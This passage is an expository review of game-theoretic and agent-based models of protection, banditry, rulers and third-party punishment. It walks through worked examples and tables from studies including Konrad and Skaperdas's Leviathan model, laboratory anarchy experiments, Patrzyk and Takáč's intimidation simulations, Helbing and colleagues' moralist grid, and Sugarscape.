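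Protection takes fewer resources when it is shared, but sharing creates two problems that private fences don't have. First, as in the public goods game, members are tempted to free-ride, enjoying the protection without contributing. Second, as Konrad and Skaperdas (2010) point out in *The market for protection and the origin of the state*, guards such as soldiers and policemen can take even more from people than the robbers they are supposed to keep away.

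### Guarding alone or together

*Seeking Protection and the Origin of the State* (Wilhite, 2001) describes Wilhite's simulation *Protection and social order*, in which each agent decides whether to be a peasant or a bandit. Each peasant also decides how much to spend on her own protection and how much to give to a common defence. The common defence is more effective, but it covers everyone, including those who gave nothing. Wilhite wanted to know when peasants would contribute to it rather than free-ride.

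These agents look at how well others are doing, whereas Grossman and Kim's producers work out their best choice. The least successful agents have the strongest reason to change. This should weaken the common defence, since a free-rider always does a little better than a contributor under the same protection. Wilhite therefore planned variants that might counteract it. In some, agents base their choices on what their neighbours do. In others, they can force each other to contribute, or form smaller communities that can monitor free-riders more closely. If a community settles on a positive level of common protection, Wilhite calls this the emergence of a state.

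Peasants in the 2006 model can also move from one protection provider to another. According to Koubele's *A Competition on Market with Protection* (2015), this mobility lowers the price of protection. But Wilhite's providers never go to war with each other. Konrad and Skaperdas, who model providers that do, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion.

### Why self-governing groups stay small

Konrad and Skaperdas start from anarchy, where each peasant spends a share x of her time guarding and the rest farming. She keeps a share p(x) of her harvest, so her gain is p(x) × (1 − x). In their simplest example, p(x) = x, and her best choice is to guard for half her time. If farming full-time would yield one sack, she grows half a sack and keeps half of that, or 0.25 sacks.

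The bandits divide what the peasants lose. As in the village with fixed fences, peasants and bandits gain equally when the proportion of peasants equals the share of the harvest that each peasant keeps, which here is half. A village of 100 therefore has 50 bandits and grows 25 sacks. It would grow 100 if everyone farmed full-time, but it loses 50 because the bandits don't farm and 25 because the peasants spend time standing guard.

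Peasants can also form groups. If members spend an average share z of their time on the group's defence, each gets as much protection as she would from spending a share f(z) guarding alone, where f(z) is larger than z. Konrad and Skaperdas often use the square root for f. In that case, if members spend a quarter of their time on average, each is as well protected as if she spent half her time guarding alone.

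However, in a group of k peasants, an extra hour from one member raises the average contribution by only 1/k of an hour. She bears the full cost and would often do better to spend the hour on her own fence. She contributes only up to the point where f′(z), the extra protection from a slightly higher average contribution, equals k. With the square root, this gives z = 1/(4k²), so doubling the size of the group cuts each member's contribution by three quarters. These functions give the following results:

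| Arrangement | Time for shared protection | Time for own protection | Share of harvest kept | Peasant's gain (sacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Voluntary group of 10 | 0.25% | 47% | 52% | 0.27 |
| Voluntary group of 5 | 1% | 44.5% | 54.5% | 0.30 |
| Voluntary group of 2 | 6.25% | 34% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Best choice for a group of any size | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 0.39 |

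Ten peasants who contribute voluntarily gain almost nothing from being in a group. Konrad and Skaperdas conclude that groups will shrink to the smallest size at which shared protection works. Everyone, including the bandits, still does better than in anarchy. If the whole village lives in pairs, about 41 people steal instead of 50, and each gets 0.35 sacks because there is more to steal and less competition.

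### A ruler who protects and taxes

A ruler can end free-riding by hiring full-time guards and making everyone pay for them. Konrad and Skaperdas call this ruler Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book about the sovereign. Leviathan also employs a fixed number of praetorians, an elite corps that supervises the guards and helps collect tribute.

Suppose a Leviathan with ten praetorians takes over the village of 100, and peasants can hide as much from the ruler as they could from bandits. Eighteen guards are enough to stop all banditry, which leaves 72 peasants to farm. They still spend half their time on guarding, so the village grows 36 sacks, and each peasant still ends up with 0.25 sacks. Each guard and praetorian also gets 0.25 sacks. The remaining 11 sacks, the entire improvement over anarchy, go to the Leviathan.

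Konrad and Skaperdas think peasants are probably worse at resisting an organised ruler than at resisting scattered bandits. In their example, a peasant who spends a share x of her time on guarding keeps only x² of her harvest. Her best response is to guard for two thirds of her time. She then grows a third of a sack and keeps four ninths of it, or about 0.15 sacks. Her security has fallen from 50% to 44%, even though no bandits attack her.

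Total output in this village is 27 sacks, slightly more than in anarchy, and Leviathan gets 12 of them. With 20 praetorians, output would drop to 24 sacks, less than in anarchy, when half the villagers were bandits. Peasants would farm more if Leviathan could credibly promise to take less, but nobody can enforce such a promise.

This protection is a form of extortion, since the peasants pay their protector in large part not to rob them. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly makes the same comparison for real states, calling them "quintessential protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy". He argues that, at least in Europe over the past few centuries, rulers behaved more like self-seeking entrepreneurs who used force than like parties to a social contract.

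### Lords at war

Leviathan's profits attract competitors. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, these rival lords fight over peasants. Each hires warriors as well as guards and praetorians, and his share of the peasants depends on the strength of his army relative to the others. The peasants can't leave their land, so a lord gains nothing by charging them less. Competition would lower prices for customers in an ordinary market, but it doesn't do so for these peasants.

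Every new lord raises the demand for warriors, who have to come from the same population as the farmers. New lords keep appearing until lords do no better than farmers. By then, fighting over the gains from shared protection has used up nearly all of them. If peasants resist lords as effectively as they resist bandits, a population of 100 ends up with about 50 farmers, as in anarchy. In anarchy the other 50 would be bandits. Here about 12 are guards and 38 are warriors, praetorians and lords, all of whom also live off the farmers.

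The next table compares the outcomes per 100 people, again using the example functions and giving Leviathan ten praetorians.

| Arrangement | Farmers | Sacks grown | Ordinary person's gain | Ruler's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 50 | 25 | 0.25 | no ruler |
| Voluntary groups of two | 59 | 35 | 0.35 | no ruler |
| Leviathan, if peasants resist as well as before | 72 | 36 | 0.25 | 11 |
| Leviathan, if peasants resist less well | 81 | 27 | 0.15 | 12 |
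| Competing lords | about 50 | about 25 | 0.25 | about 0.25 per lord |

Ordinary people are best off in small self-governing groups, but these don't last once there are lords nearby. A self-governing village has to fight for its independence, and the time its people spend as soldiers leaves too little for farming and keeping out bandits. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, citizens of a self-governing state always end up with less than a lord's peasants, even assuming nobody shirks military service. Several warring lords are therefore the arrangement most likely to survive, although it is also about the least productive.

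Konrad and Skaperdas show this last result only for particular functions, and say that other functions might allow self-government to survive. They also assume that the number of bandits doesn't affect the share a peasant keeps, whereas it does in Grossman and Kim's model. They report that, in preliminary work, relaxing this assumption has not changed their main conclusions.

### Peasants who can leave

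The gloomy result depends heavily on peasants being unable to move. Koubele adds taxation to the model and lets peasants move to lords who charge less. If moving is difficult enough, lords may still take as much as they can. As the difficulty approaches zero, a lord has to cut taxes towards zero or stop providing guards. Whether moving is hard or easy, lords keep hiring warriors unless they collect no taxes or provide no guards, so cheaper protection doesn't bring peace.

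Koubele also built an agent-based simulation with territory and distances, in which lords compete on taxes only if they consider the long-term effects of their actions. A short-sighted lord takes into account the income lost by a tax cut but not the peasants it will attract later.

Medieval Iceland may be a real case of mobile peasants. Koubele, citing the economist David Friedman, describes chieftains who enforced property rights but claimed no territory, so a farmer could switch to a different chieftain without moving house. War between chieftains was rare for most of the period from the tenth to the thirteenth century, but civil war eventually broke out, and Iceland came under the Norwegian king in 1262. Farmers' ability to leave may have restrained the chieftains for a long time, though a single case is weak evidence.

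Some people willingly submit to a protector, as language-model agents do in one simulated society. The peasants in Konrad and Skaperdas's model cannot choose whether to submit, and they would benefit more from a right to leave than from a better army.

### A simulation of the anarchy case

In 2013 Steven Doubleday published *Market for Protection*, a program based on Konrad and Skaperdas's theory, in the Computational Model Library. It replaces the theory's general protection function with a contest function. Each peasant starts with a random division of effort between work and protection, rather than calculating how much to guard, and then meets another agent at random.

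An agent whose payoff is above the survival threshold has one descendant, and an agent above a higher "thrive" threshold has two. Peasants inherit their parent's protection share, so shares that bring higher payoffs should become more common. The listed rules include no mutation, so selection can act only on the shares the first peasants happened to draw.

With the thresholds, the most profitable level of protection isn't necessarily the one that spreads, whereas under the replicator dynamics a higher payoff always means more descendants. If an agent needs 0.2 sacks to survive and 0.4 to thrive, a cautious peasant who gets 0.3 every time leaves one descendant. A careless peasant who gets 0.9 half the time and nothing otherwise also leaves one on average, although her average gain is 50% higher.

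The release notes for the first version describe a "partial implementation of bandits and peasants in the anarchy condition". Version 1.1.0 adds fixes and a setting for how agents shift between roles. The program has no self-governing groups, Leviathan or lords, so it can't test Konrad and Skaperdas's claims about which of them survives.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) tested a version of Grossman and Kim's guarding model on 63 students. Three groups of ten played without a government. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose whether to produce or steal, and producers chose how much time to spend on defence. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Type A". Players couldn't talk to each other, so they couldn't agree not to steal.

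The incentive to steal was strong. If all ten produced and nobody spent time on defence, each would earn $6 a round, but a single thief among nine undefended producers would take $54. Duffy and Kim also made thieves very effective by setting θ to 3.4. With these settings, the theory predicted that seven of the ten would steal, the producers would spend 70% of their time on defence, and output would be only 9% of its potential.

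The players came fairly close. Over the last ten rounds, an average of 7.5 out of ten stole and producers spent 56% of their time on defence, which implies output of about 11% of potential. In one group, defence was so weak that everyone chose to steal in two rounds, including the last, and there was nothing to take. Of the 30 players, 11 stole in all of the last ten rounds and only two produced in all of them. The other 17 switched between the two.

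Another three groups had an eleventh player, the "government agent", who announced at the start of each round how much time all producers had to spend on defence. If producers had to spend 80% of their time on it, theft paid less than production whatever the others did. All three government agents discovered this, and over the last ten rounds fewer than one player in ten stole. Output rose to about 20% of potential. A producer could earn $1.20 a round, while the predicted earnings without a government were $0.41 for producers and $0.60 for thieves.

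All three agents then tried to do better by lowering defence to 70%, which relied on the players continuing to produce. The players had been honest in the previous rounds, when defence made theft unprofitable, but each time it was lowered, between four and eight of the ten turned to theft.

Duffy and Kim conclude that a state can solve the problem of free-riding on defence. Their design doesn't really test this, because every producer's payoff depended on the producers' average level of defence, so nobody could save money by defending less than the others. The experiment is better evidence for the value of committing to a level of defence in advance, which Grossman and Kim's individual producers can't do.

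The agent also earned the same as a producer, so it had no reason to extort anything. Konrad and Skaperdas's Leviathan has the same power to stop theft but keeps the proceeds. Duffy and Kim left the case of a self-interested ruler to later research.

Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, gave people much more freedom. Their design drew on Powell and Wilson's 2008 experiment on "Hobbesian jungles". Each session had six players, who received 19 to 29 units each depending on their quiz scores. A unit earned money every second unless its owner converted it into defence or offence. A player with the average of 24 units who never armed and was never robbed could earn about $44 in 40 minutes. Everyone could talk in a public chat room, but the software had no way to make promises binding.

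In one version of the experiment, players could also form groups, an option inspired by the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that people without a state would join protective associations. Members pooled their defence automatically, could lend each other their offence, and had a private chat room. Nobody could expel a member who contributed nothing.

The chance of a successful attack follows the simple contest function, so with six units of offence against six of defence it is 50%. If the target joins two others who also have six units of defence each, the chance falls to 25%. But groups can just as easily help attackers. If the attacker borrows six units of offence from each of two friends, the chance returns to 50%, and a successful attack now takes three units instead of one.

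Smith and colleagues found that letting players form groups didn't increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. This weakens the hope that people will organise their own protection if given the means, especially as these players could talk as much as they liked.

*Violence, Access, and Competition in the Market for Protection* (2013) comes closest to testing Konrad and Skaperdas's model of competing lords with real people. Some players were "peasants" who generated wealth, and others were "elites" who could use violence. When elites had greater access to peasants, they fought each other far more, which destroyed wealth, but they took markedly less tribute from the peasants.

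## Agents that fight or punish on behalf of others

A third-party enforcer is an agent that fights or punishes, at a loss to itself, over a wrong done to another agent. An example is a villager who fights a thief in her neighbour's field. Unlike guards and lords, who protect farmers in return for wages or tribute, she isn't paid. She may be injured, and if thieves become more cautious afterwards, the villagers who stayed in bed benefit as much as she does.

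Honest villagers who never fight get the same protection as enforcers without the injuries, so selection should favour them. They are second-order free-riders, because they contribute to the common good but leave its enforcement to others. Once the enforcers have died out, nothing stops the thieves. The same problem arises in Robert Axelrod's norms game. Enforcers might still survive if fighting earned them something that free-riders lack, such as a reputation, or if they seldom competed directly with free-riders. Researchers have simulated both possibilities.

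### A round of trade and fighting

Patrzyk and Takáč (2017), in *Cooperation Via Intimidation*, simulated societies in which agents benefit from looking dangerous. In Model 1, agents fight only over their own dealings. A round goes like this:

1. The program picks a fifth of the agents, pairs them at random and assigns eight observers to each pair. In a village of 50, five pairs play while the other 40 agents watch.
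2. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that thinks it is weaker than its partner cooperates, and one that thinks it is stronger defects.
3. The two then fight or retreat, depending on their strategies and again on how strong they think they are. Losing a fight costs 9 units, about as much as an agent gains by defecting, and giving in costs 6. The winner pays too: 3, 6 or 9 units, depending on the run.
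4. After a fight, the loser and the observers remember the winner as tough and pass the news on to 5 or 20 others.

After 200 rounds, a new generation replaces the old one under the replicator dynamics. Its members inherit strategies but no memories.

Patrzyk and Takáč simulated agents that follow one of four strategies. Pacifists never fight, avengers attack partners who defected, bullies attack partners who cooperated, and harassers attack either kind. Everyone starts as a pacifist, and the other strategies enter by mutation. The simulations covered 54 combinations of settings and ran for 2,000 generations each.

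Harassers generally did best. They attack cooperators, which are mostly agents that estimate they are weaker, so harassers can win easily in front of an audience. Avengers instead attack defectors, which tend to be stronger.

Patrzyk and Takáč conclude that harassing is the most successful strategy under all conditions, but bullies outnumbered harassers in all six runs with 500 agents and the highest cost of winning. Bullies avoid fights after both players have defected. Winning such a fight has a high cost because the two are usually well matched, and in a large society few future partners will hear who won.

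### How mutual fear produces cooperation

Agents' strengths average 10, with a standard deviation of 1. If an agent is stronger than its partner by s (negative if it is weaker), it thinks it is stronger with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.8s))

Two equally strong agents each have an independent 50% chance of cooperating, so both cooperate in a quarter of their games. Across pairs of all strengths, Patrzyk and Takáč found that mutual cooperation averaged about 20% when reputation had no effect. In most games, the stronger agent exploited the weaker one.

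When reputation is switched on, an agent adds a bonus of 1, 3 or 6 to its estimate of the strength of anyone it remembers as tough. If two equally strong agents remember each other as tough and the bonus is 3, each has only an 8% chance of thinking it is the stronger, so both cooperate in 84% of their games. With a bonus of 6, both cooperate in 98%.

This works only if both agents are wrong. If A fears B but B has never heard of A, A almost always cooperates while B still defects half the time, which makes A easier to exploit.

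The next table gives the share of games that ended in mutual cooperation, averaged over the other settings.

| Number of agents | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 3 | Bonus of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 60% | 73% |
| 100 | 28% | 41% | 48% |
| 500 | 21% | 23% | 24% |

In one run with 50 agents and the largest bonus, both agents cooperated in 75% of games, although 89% of the agents were harassers. With 500 agents and the same settings, one agent exploited the other in 59% of games, and both cooperated in 24%. Fights were rare in both societies. In the large one, the weaker agent usually gave in, while in the small one, agents were often too afraid of each other to start a conflict.

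Agents in the small society mostly deal honestly and rarely use violence. However, nearly all of them would attack any partner they thought they could beat, so their behaviour is moral-like only in the weak sense that they refrain from attacking when they expect to lose.

### Who remembers whom

An agent can remember at most 50 others, which is everyone in a village of 50, half of a village of 100 and a tenth of a society of 500. If each agent remembered a random 50 of the others and the bonus were 6, the formula would give mutual cooperation in about 54% of games among 100 agents and 26% among 500, compared with 48% and 24% in the simulations. The memory limit could therefore explain most of the decline in cooperation, which probably depends on the chance of meeting a familiar agent rather than on population size.

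More gossip can't help much once the agents' memories are full. In villages of 50 with the largest bonus, telling 20 others about a fight instead of 5 raised cooperation by about four percentage points. Patrzyk and Takáč judged the overall effect of more gossip negligible.

The largest bonus is also implausible, because it makes an agent of average strength look stronger than any agent likely to exist, and agents never correct the mistake. Selection changes their fighting strategies but not how they judge strength. If perception could also evolve, mutual fear might not last, because an agent that judged strength accurately could exploit everyone who feared it without being intimidated itself.

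Patrzyk and Takáč's agents also get their information without giving up any resources. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, Berger and De Silva (2021) find that successful deterrence is never evolutionarily stable if checking a defender's reputation lowers a challenger's payoff even slightly. This is because challengers have no reason to check when every defender retaliates. Berger and De Silva also find that rich information about defenders' past actions makes deterrence break down, while minimal information can sustain it. More gossip may therefore not always make a society more peaceful.

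A reputation for toughness is less useful where the police are reliable. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, Nowak and colleagues (2016) simulated aggressive agents, who attacked anyone who looked weaker, and honour agents, who always fought back, even against stronger opponents. Other agents called the police, or fought back only when they expected to win. Honour agents survived where the authorities were ineffective, even in very harsh environments, and their numbers rose and fell after those of the aggressive agents. Without honour agents, aggressive ones took over wherever policing was weak. Both types died out where policing was reliable. Honour agents fight to defend their own reputations, but where policing is weak, their neighbours benefit too.

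### Rangers and thugs

In Patrzyk and Takáč's Model 2, some observers join the fights they watch. Rangers attack agents they have seen defect, and thugs attack agents they have seen cooperate. Each side's combined strength determines its chance of winning. Everyone on the winning side gains a reputation for toughness, so even a weak agent can become feared by joining a strong group.

Agents also lose little by joining an attack. If n agents attack together, each loses 6/n² units, so a lone attacker loses 6, while three attackers lose about 0.67 each, or 2 in total. A larger group therefore reduces the total loss as well as each member's share. This assumption and the gain in reputation make the usual reasons for leaving enforcement to others much weaker.

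Thugs estimate whether they outnumber rangers and defect if they think they do, however weak they are individually. Their initial estimate gives them a slight majority, and they revise it as they watch fights.

Patrzyk and Takáč tried three rules for rangers. Under the first, rangers always cooperate. Under the second, they defect against anyone they remember defecting, and under the third they also defect against agents who stay neutral in fights.

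Rangers who always cooperated lost to thugs in every run. They punished defectors, but the punishment didn't outweigh what thugs could gain by exploiting them in the next game. Rangers who defected against known defectors could win in small societies. In a run with 100 agents, they made up about three quarters of the population, and both players cooperated in 86% of games. With 500 agents and the same rule, thugs took over and 98% of games ended in mutual defection. Rangers couldn't remember enough of the thugs, so they kept cooperating with them.

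Even in small societies the result depended on chance. Patrzyk and Takáč repeated the runs with 50 and 100 agents ten times for each of 12 combinations of settings, leaving out the rangers who always cooperate. Rangers won 65% of these 120 runs. There seems to be a tipping point at which one coalition becomes large enough to intimidate everyone else and then stays in power. The thugs' initial optimism made little difference, since rangers still won 63% of the time when the thugs started out believing they had a huge majority.

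Letting bystanders fight can either raise or lower mutual cooperation compared with Model 1, in which they do not interfere. In the first set of runs with 50 or 100 agents, mutual cooperation was between 76% and 90% when rangers prevailed and below 1% when thugs did. Rangers had a 65% chance of prevailing, so the average was about 55%, compared with 47% in Model 1 for societies of the same sizes. In societies of 500, letting bystanders fight reduced mutual cooperation from more than 20% to almost nothing.

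The risk arises because fighting in groups helps either side, as it did in Smith and colleagues' experiment. When a society gains people willing to fight for others, they won't necessarily fight for the victim.

Patrzyk and Takáč interpret morality as a way of controlling other people's behaviour. Rangers benefit when others cooperate, but their alliance does well only if they also restrain themselves. In the simulation, the rangers' rule requires this restraint. No agent can join the rangers' fights while exploiting everyone it can, so the simulation can't show whether such hypocrites would undermine the alliance.

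### Moralists in a mixed crowd

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, include hypocrites of this kind. Their agents play the public goods game in groups of five, with a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of r. There are four strategies:

- Cooperators contribute and never punish.
- Defectors neither contribute nor punish.
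- Moralists contribute and punish those who don't.
- Immoralists punish those who don't contribute, but contribute nothing themselves.

A punisher imposes a fine of β/4 on each non-contributor in the group and pays γ/4 each time. Suppose that among an agent's four partners, n contribute, p punish and d don't contribute. The gains are then:

- cooperator: r(n + 1)/5 − 1
- defector: rn/5 − βp/4
- moralist: a cooperator's gain minus γd/4
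- immoralist: a defector's gain minus γd/4

For example, if r = 4.4, β and γ are both 0.1, and an agent's partners are two moralists, a cooperator and a defector, the agent would get 2.59 as a defector, 2.565 as an immoralist, 2.52 as a cooperator and 2.495 as a moralist. The moralist does worst because it contributes as much as the cooperator and also gives up some of its payoff to punish.

In a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, cooperators therefore displace moralists. Once the fines disappear, defectors displace cooperators. Everyone ends up with nothing, just as they would have without punishment.

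The fine in this example is also too small to make a self-interested agent contribute. A contributor gets back r/5 of her contribution, so contributing lowers her payoff by 0.12, while the fine for not contributing is only 0.1 even if all four partners punish. Moralists still win with these numbers when the agents are placed on a grid.

### How neighbourhoods save the moralists

On the grid, each agent has four neighbours and belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. Agents usually copy neighbours that have a higher total gain. An agent copies a neighbour with a probability of 88% if the neighbour's total gain is 1 higher than the agent's, and 12% if it is 1 lower.

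Helbing and colleagues placed equal numbers of cooperators, defectors, moralists and immoralists at random on a 100 by 100 grid. With r = 4.4 and β = γ = 0.1, defectors were the most common type after 10 iterations, because the cooperators and moralists scattered among them were easy to exploit. After 100 iterations immoralists had almost disappeared, and cooperators were the most common type because neighbouring cooperators shared the proceeds of their contributions. By iteration 500, cooperators and moralists formed separate clusters with defectors between them. By iteration 2,000 the cooperators were gone, and moralists far outnumbered the few remaining defectors.

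Moralists can win because they and cooperators form separate clusters. Each cluster gains or loses ground mainly against defectors, and moralists fare better against defectors than cooperators do. Moralists soon take over the areas that cooperators lose to defectors.

The grid also spreads the losses from punishing across many agents. Suppose a lone defector appears deep inside a cluster of moralists. With β = γ = 0.1, it loses 0.5 in fines across its five groups. The moralists also lose 0.5 in total by punishing it, but 12 of them share that loss, and none loses more than 0.05. The defector still earns more than its neighbours and can spread, but its lead is smaller than it would be among cooperators. Over thousands of iterations, a small difference like this can determine which strategy occupies the area.

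The next table shows how the survivors depend on the settings.

| Multiplier (r) | Fine (β) | Cost of punishing (γ) | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | moralists and a few defectors |
| 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | cooperators and defectors |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | moralists and defectors |
| 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.005 | moralists and immoralists |

At each multiplier Helbing and colleagues tried, moralists displaced all other agents if the fine was high enough. With a larger multiplier, the fine could be smaller relative to the payoff that punishers gave up. When both the multiplier and the fine were low, defectors took over completely.

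A companion study, *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010), gives more exact thresholds for societies with three strategies. Without punishment, cooperators survive on the grid when r is above 3.74 and drive out defectors when it is above 5.49, so at r = 3.8 they would only just survive. Adding moralists who pay 0.1 to punish can eliminate defectors if the fine exceeds about 0.326. At somewhat lower fines, moralists and defectors coexist. They no longer coexist when punishing costs more than about 0.65, but a large enough fine still leaves only moralists.

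A very high fine can slow the moralists' victory over cooperators. It eliminates defectors early, after which moralists have nobody to punish and earn exactly as much as cooperators, so the border between the two groups drifts at random. Moralists usually win because they are already in the majority, but some simulations took up to ten million iterations. Rare mutations speed this up considerably by producing a few new defectors, which puts cooperators at a disadvantage again.

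### Hypocrites who help

Immoralists usually die out quickly because they lose payoff both by punishing others and by being fined themselves. But when r = 3.5, β = 0.12 and γ = 0.005, they outlast ordinary defectors. In this society, cooperators disappeared within 250 iterations, and only moralists and immoralists were left after 12,000.

Immoralists, who punish other defectors while defecting themselves, survive by exploiting neighbouring moralists. They also help the moralists by adding to the fines on ordinary defectors. Helbing and colleagues call this an "unholy collaboration". It is fragile, and immoralists survive in only a small range of settings, because higher fines hurt them and punishing others can reduce their own payoff too much.

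In the companion study, immoralists can also help cooperators who never punish. At r = 3.8, this requires a cost of punishing below 0.095. Cooperators provide the wealth, immoralists keep other defectors away, and the two spread together in a nearly constant ratio. Raising the fine eventually ends this partnership, because immoralists also punish each other. At a cost of 0.01, ordinary defectors return once the fine exceeds about 2.17, and above 3.88 immoralists disappear, leaving the same population as there would be without punishment.

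### Fixed partners and a public record

The grid simulations ran with as many as nine million agents, while Patrzyk and Takáč's rangers already failed in a population of 500. The grid agents don't remember or recognise anybody, but they deal with the same few neighbours throughout, which keeps moralists together and lets them benefit from each other's contributions. Patrzyk and Takáč attribute the rangers' failures in large populations to random mixing, and expect local interactions to help.

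The neighbours needn't live close together. Helbing and colleagues got similar results when they rewired almost all the links at random but left every agent with four fixed partners. Moralists also displaced cooperators in groups of up to 25 members. If everyone interacts with everyone else, though, the researchers expect defection to win as usual, and they suggest that communities beyond a certain size need laws and police.

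The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted in Physics World's *Physicists study how moral behaviour evolved* (2010), agreed that such a model should include small-scale interactions but thought it should also include family ties, since people treat close relatives differently. A more serious omission is that no agent on the grid punishes cooperators, so the moralists never face an equivalent of the thugs that defeated the rangers. Helbing and colleagues left that case for later work.

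A reliable public record of reputations might replace fixed neighbours. Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, study a well-mixed population in which one agent at a time can give up c to give another a larger benefit b. An enforcer helps a new partner if another agent has just helped the enforcer. Otherwise, it helps partners with a good reputation and punishes those with a bad one.

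Without punishment, agents who follow the two helping rules can coexist with defectors and make up (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the population, or three quarters if b = 5 and c = 1. Punishment raises this share. It also raises average welfare, even after subtracting the losses to punishers and their targets, if b is large enough relative to c and each punishment hurts its target enough relative to the punisher's own loss.

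Defectors again protect the enforcers from free-riders, though in a different way than on the grid. An agent who helps everyone will eventually help a defector, which gives her a bad reputation and makes her a target for punishment. Without defectors, she would keep her good reputation while avoiding the work of enforcement, and agents like her could gradually replace the enforcers. Sasaki and Uchida report that the remaining defectors also keep out antisocial punishers.

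This requires everyone to see the same record, with no mistakes in it. Patrzyk and Takáč's large society lacked this kind of information. The enforcers must also start above a certain share of the population, or they die out and everybody defects.

Enforcement is easier to sustain if cooperators must punish. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume this in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, which rules out second-order free-riders, who cooperate but don't punish. In a well-mixed population playing in groups of five, with r = 4, a fine of 0.8 from each punisher and a cost of 0.1 per punishment, cooperation spreads once more than one agent in six cooperates.

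Feng and colleagues then divide the population into two groups, and the cooperators in each group punish only the other group's defectors. The groups could be, for example, farmers and herders who share a valley. Cooperation can last if the two sides punish each other's defectors equally hard. But if the herders' fines are too weak, farmers start to defect. That leaves fewer cooperating farmers to punish the herders, who then defect as well.

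## Moral agents in the Sugarscape simulation

In most of the models so far, an agent that does badly changes its role or copies a neighbour, but in Sugarscape an agent that runs out of sugar dies. Epstein and Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996) places simulated people on a landscape where sugar grows. Each agent has a limited range of vision and a metabolism, the amount of sugar it burns whenever it moves. It goes to the richest spot it can see and eats the sugar there.

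In the first version, the landscape is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose opposite edges join, according to JuliaDynamics, a group that publishes simulation software. Even without theft, some agents end up far richer than others. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Societies and Virtual Violence* reports that when Epstein and Axtell made two regions rich in sugar, a few agents with good eyesight and a low metabolism built up large stocks, while others with poor eyesight and a high metabolism barely survived or died where sugar was scarce.

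Space, scarcity and death change the effects of theft in Sugarscape. In the village of farmers and thieves, the thieves divided the takings from every field, but a Sugarscape agent can rob only somebody nearby. Food grows at a limited rate, so even an honest newcomer leaves less for everyone else. If a thief takes a neighbour's last food, the neighbour starves and can't be robbed again. A Sugarscape society can also die out, whereas the village always had 100 people, however badly they fared.

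### Evolving rules for treating others

Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, used a Sugarscape world to see whether natural selection would give agents a moral sense. Two hundred agents start on a grid of 30 by 30 cells and can see three cells in each of four directions. They lose 10 units of health per round and gain up to 20 by reaching a cell with food. They die when their health runs out or after 100 rounds, whichever comes first.

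An agent can wander, forage, steal 25 units of health from another agent, or share a quarter of its own health. None of these actions protects it, so its security depends entirely on how others behave. Each agent follows five to seven rules. Under one possible rule, an agent with health below 20 steals from the closest agent if that agent is less than 10 rounds old. If no rule applies, the agent forages.

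Agents can mate once they are 18 rounds old and have at least 50 units of health. Their child gets a quarter of each parent's health and a random mixture of their rules, with a 2% chance of mutation. Rules therefore spread if the agents that carry them live long enough to have children, whether or not the rules make those agents behave kindly.

To measure a society's moral sense, Spronck and Berendsen used Jaffe's scheme, which sorts actions by whether they help or harm the individual and society. Stealing counts as "destructive egoism" and sharing as "true altruism". Foraging and wandering count as "social investment", which harms neither the agent nor society. The researchers worked out the mix of actions over the last 5,000 of 20,000 rounds, counting only agents that had reached mating age and ignoring any action that made up less than 1% of the total.

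Foraging hardly counts as "social investment", since a forager feeds only itself. Agents that never interacted would get a perfect score for avoiding harm.

The next table shows the average percentage of actions over 20 societies for each design. Wandering makes up the rest.

| Design | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| Family, with a parental instinct | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
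| Family, no stealing, 900 agents at the start | 82.1 | not possible | 15.5 |
| Memory | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| Reputation based on gifts minus thefts | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Reputation, friendly for life after one gift | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
| Reputation, hostile for life after one theft | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

In the minimal design, nearly half of all actions were thefts. This isn't surprising, because a theft yields 25 units, a foraging trip yields at most 20, and nobody punishes thieves. When Spronck and Berendsen made food more plentiful, agents stole even more, perhaps because well-fed neighbours were more worth robbing.

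### Why sharing rarely evolved

When Spronck and Berendsen first added family relations, all 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. For its first five rounds, a child can see only one cell away and eat only three units at a time. It starts with 40 units of health and loses 10 per round, so a single theft is usually fatal unless a parent helps. The researchers then gave parents an instinct to feed their child whenever none of their rules applied. The societies survived, but hardly any sharing evolved because the instinct had made it unnecessary.

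Sharing did evolve in simulations where agents had neither the instinct nor the option to steal. Agents filled all 900 cells in these runs, so that enough of them might share from the start. Only 20 of 2,000 societies survived. The environment killed almost every society that didn't happen to find the right rules early. In the 20 survivors, parents fed their children, and sharing made up an average of 15.5% of actions.

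Agents with a memory tracked how much each neighbour had given them and taken from them. They stole less than agents in the minimal design but did not share more. Spronck and Berendsen suggest that agents live too briefly and move too much to meet the same individuals often. This was less of a problem for the moralists in Helbing and colleagues' simulation, who kept the same four neighbours throughout.

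Reputation makes this record public. Patrzyk and Takáč's agents gained their reputations by winning fights, whereas these agents gain theirs by sharing or stealing. When reputation depended on an agent's gifts minus its thefts, the results were much the same as with memory. When a single gift marked an agent as friendly for life, sharing rose to 3.7%, and agents evolved rules for giving to friendly or neutral neighbours. Giving may have been worthwhile under this rule because one gift secured a good reputation that no later theft could spoil.

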